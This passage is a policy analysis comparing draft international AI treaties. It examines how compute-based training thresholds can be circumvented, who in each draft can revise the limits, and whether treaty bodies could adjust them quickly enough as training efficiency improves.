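The total computation used in training became a useful guide to a model's ability when most of it went into pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Companies have since put much more into post-training, especially reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. According to xAI, Grok 4 used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, so an official who counted only pre-training would record about half the total.

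Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether compute from post-training and later use should count toward the threshold. Whoever writes the counting rule can therefore change which models the threshold covers without changing the number. Scholefield and colleagues would have the safety institutes set both the rule and the threshold.

Total training computation is also a less reliable way to rank models than it used to be. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it did more post-training on a smaller model. A rule based only on training computation would treat GPT-4.5 as the more dangerous of the two, even though it is the weaker model.

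The November draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for training existing models further. The limit applies to each run, and the draft has no rule for adding successive runs together. A company could propose ten runs of 9×10^22 FLOP and put 9×10^23 FLOP into an old model, nine times what the limit seems to allow. Each run would need American and Chinese approval, so inspectors could refuse, but negotiators could close the gap by adding one sentence to the draft.

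Training totals exclude the computation a model uses after training. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o-series, work through a problem at length before answering, and usually do better when they can work longer. Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that on some tasks a developer could use roughly ten times less training computation and compensate by using ten to a hundred times more on each answer. On such tasks, a lawful model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^25 for any customer willing to pay. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan relies heavily on training remaining the main source of progress, and that this may be changing.

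*Keep the Future Human* deals with use more directly than the other drafts because Aguirre also caps how fast a model runs, at 10^20 FLOP/s. That is the rated speed of about 100,000 H100 chips, so the cap would affect only enormous systems. It doesn't limit how long a system works on a problem, so a slower system could still solve it, though the authorities would have more time to notice.

### Who could move the limits

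| Draft | Who moves the limit |
|---|---|
| 2023 treaty | A yearly conference of states reviews it; a future agency adjusts it |
| MAGIC | The joint laboratory |
| Jurisdictional certification | States, by agreeing on new minimum standards |
| Framework Convention | A political council, while a scientific commission decides which tier a type of model belongs in |
| *A Narrow Path*, Phase 0, with ControlAI's briefs | A national board, which takes scientific advice |
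| Belfield's plan | National governments |
| Aguirre's plan | An international agency, after discussion with member states |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | The safety institutes, with no voting rule |
| MIRI, September draft | The Director-General at once for 30 days, then a Council majority |
| MIRI, November draft | The Director-General at once for 30 days, then both the United States and China |

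Miotti's treaty makes two bodies responsible for the moratorium threshold. Article III has the states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it, and recognizes that dangerous systems will need less computation over time. Article VI makes the future agency "responsible for adjusting" both that threshold and the lower one. The annual reviews would continue once the agency exists, but the treaty does not specify which decision would apply if, for example, the agency lowered the moratorium threshold to 10^23 and the conference voted to restore the previous one.

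Before the agency exists, Article III gives the conference the task of reviewing the threshold but doesn't say how the conference can change it, and the conference has no voting rule. If states treated a new threshold as an amendment, under general treaty law it would bind only the states that accepted it, and a state that refused would keep the old limit. Article II says only that the threshold "will start at" 10^24, so Miotti probably meant later changes to need less than an amendment.

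Article VI also lets the agency lift the ban if it finds compelling evidence that it can safely build human-level AI and superintelligence. The agency would research such systems itself, so it would be judging its own readiness. Negotiators could let the agency lower the limits but allow only the conference to raise them.

ControlAI's national board could probably act faster than any conference, since it wouldn't need other countries' consent. It could also define which models need a license by their capabilities, and the prohibited behaviors apply to models of any size. Better training methods would therefore never make a prohibited system legal, although the regulator might not learn of a model that needed no license until after it was trained. The bigger problem is that the board would have authority in only one country, so a company could avoid a lower limit by training abroad. The plan's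 international phase would need a common limit, but the summary of *A Narrow Path* assigns nobody to revise it.

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the institutes that test models would also set the threshold. They would be among the first to see smaller models catching up with larger ones, and could replace computation with a better measure. However, they would have to agree among themselves, and the missing voting rule could matter even more here than in judging a single model. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends that a British law delegate technical decisions, including thresholds, but argues that the AI safety institute should not become a regulator because that would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. If testers could use their results to tighten the rules, companies might share less with them.

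### MIRI's attempt to slow the drift

The research ban in the November draft is meant to keep the compute limit meaningful. If it cut the yearly gain in training efficiency from 3× to 1.3×, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would in effect loosen about twofold over three years instead of 27-fold. Runs above 10^22 FLOP may also use only methods on the approved list, so a company that discovered a better method could not lawfully use it in a run above that size.

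Adding a method to the approved list can have the same effect as raising the limit. Ho and others estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. Approving a method that good would loosen the ban as much as raising the limit to 7.2×10^24. Diplomats would notice a sevenfold increase in the limit, but they might treat an addition to a technical list as a routine update.

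The November draft also uses tests to decide when the limits need to change. Under Article XIII, the technical body can evaluate models that companies train within the permitted range. If a model trained with 10^23 FLOP performs as well as last year's models at 3×10^23, officials have measured a threefold gain in training efficiency and can lower the limit to match. This method is sensible and more specific than anything in the other drafts. But the article covers only models that companies declare under the treaty. The strongest models would predate the treaty, and the article gives the technical body no right to test them unless somebody trains them further. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that new ways of prompting could make an old model much more capable.

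### Which arrangement could act in time

At 3× a year, a limit loses half its effect in under eight months, and at 6×, in under five. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Heim and Koessler would revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. At 3× a year, the limit would loosen by about 20 percent between reviews held every two months, but threefold between yearly conferences.

Treaty bodies rarely move that quickly. After attackers in Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent in March 2018, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took until November 2019 to add such agents to its lists, and the change took effect in June 2020. At 3× a year, a training limit would have loosened about twelvefold in those 27 months. The Montreal Protocol has a better rule. Its members can tighten the schedules for chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing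 countries and a majority of developed ones. The change binds even those who voted against it and normally takes effect six months after formal notice.

MIRI's emergency power is the fastest in any of the drafts. The Director-General can immediately change a FLOP limit, the size of an unmonitored cluster or the research rules if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The September draft allows a vote after 24 hours without consensus, so neither the United States nor China could block a lower limit alone. Under the November draft, either could do so by withholding its approval. Scher and colleagues consider the consensus rule a safeguard against pressure to relax the agreement. But the rule makes limits as hard to lower as to raise, and a fixed limit becomes less restrictive as methods improve.

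The September draft divides powers better for speed, because a technical official acts first and no single state has a veto in the council. It would be better still if lowering the limit took a simple majority and raising it took two thirds. The two governments that matter most would probably refuse to join on those terms, which is why the November draft gives each of them a veto.

A lower compute threshold is also harder to enforce. The 16 H100 chips that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only 27 days to reach 3.7×10^22 and less than four to reach 4.6×10^21. If the ban fell to those levels, officials would have to shrink the unmonitored cluster as well. Scher and colleagues already mention eight chips as a possibility, but below about that size, inspectors would be looking for equipment that fits in a closet.

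A council also could not respond in time to a sudden advance like the transformer if a company kept it secret. With the fast 8-bit arithmetic that Scher and colleagues assume, a 10,000-chip cluster reaches 10^24 FLOP in about 1.2 days, so the first evidence of the new method might be the finished model. The only protection is to set the limit well below the level that worries people, which means giving up a larger number of useful models.

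Steady progress is easier to handle because states could write a declining limit into the treaty. The limit could fall threefold each year unless members voted to hold it, so it would keep falling if they deadlocked. None of the drafts seems to include such a clause. With one, a ban that began at 10^24 FLOP would reach 5×10^23, the size of Run A, after about seven and a half months. The company would know that date when the treaty took effect and could plan its run around it.
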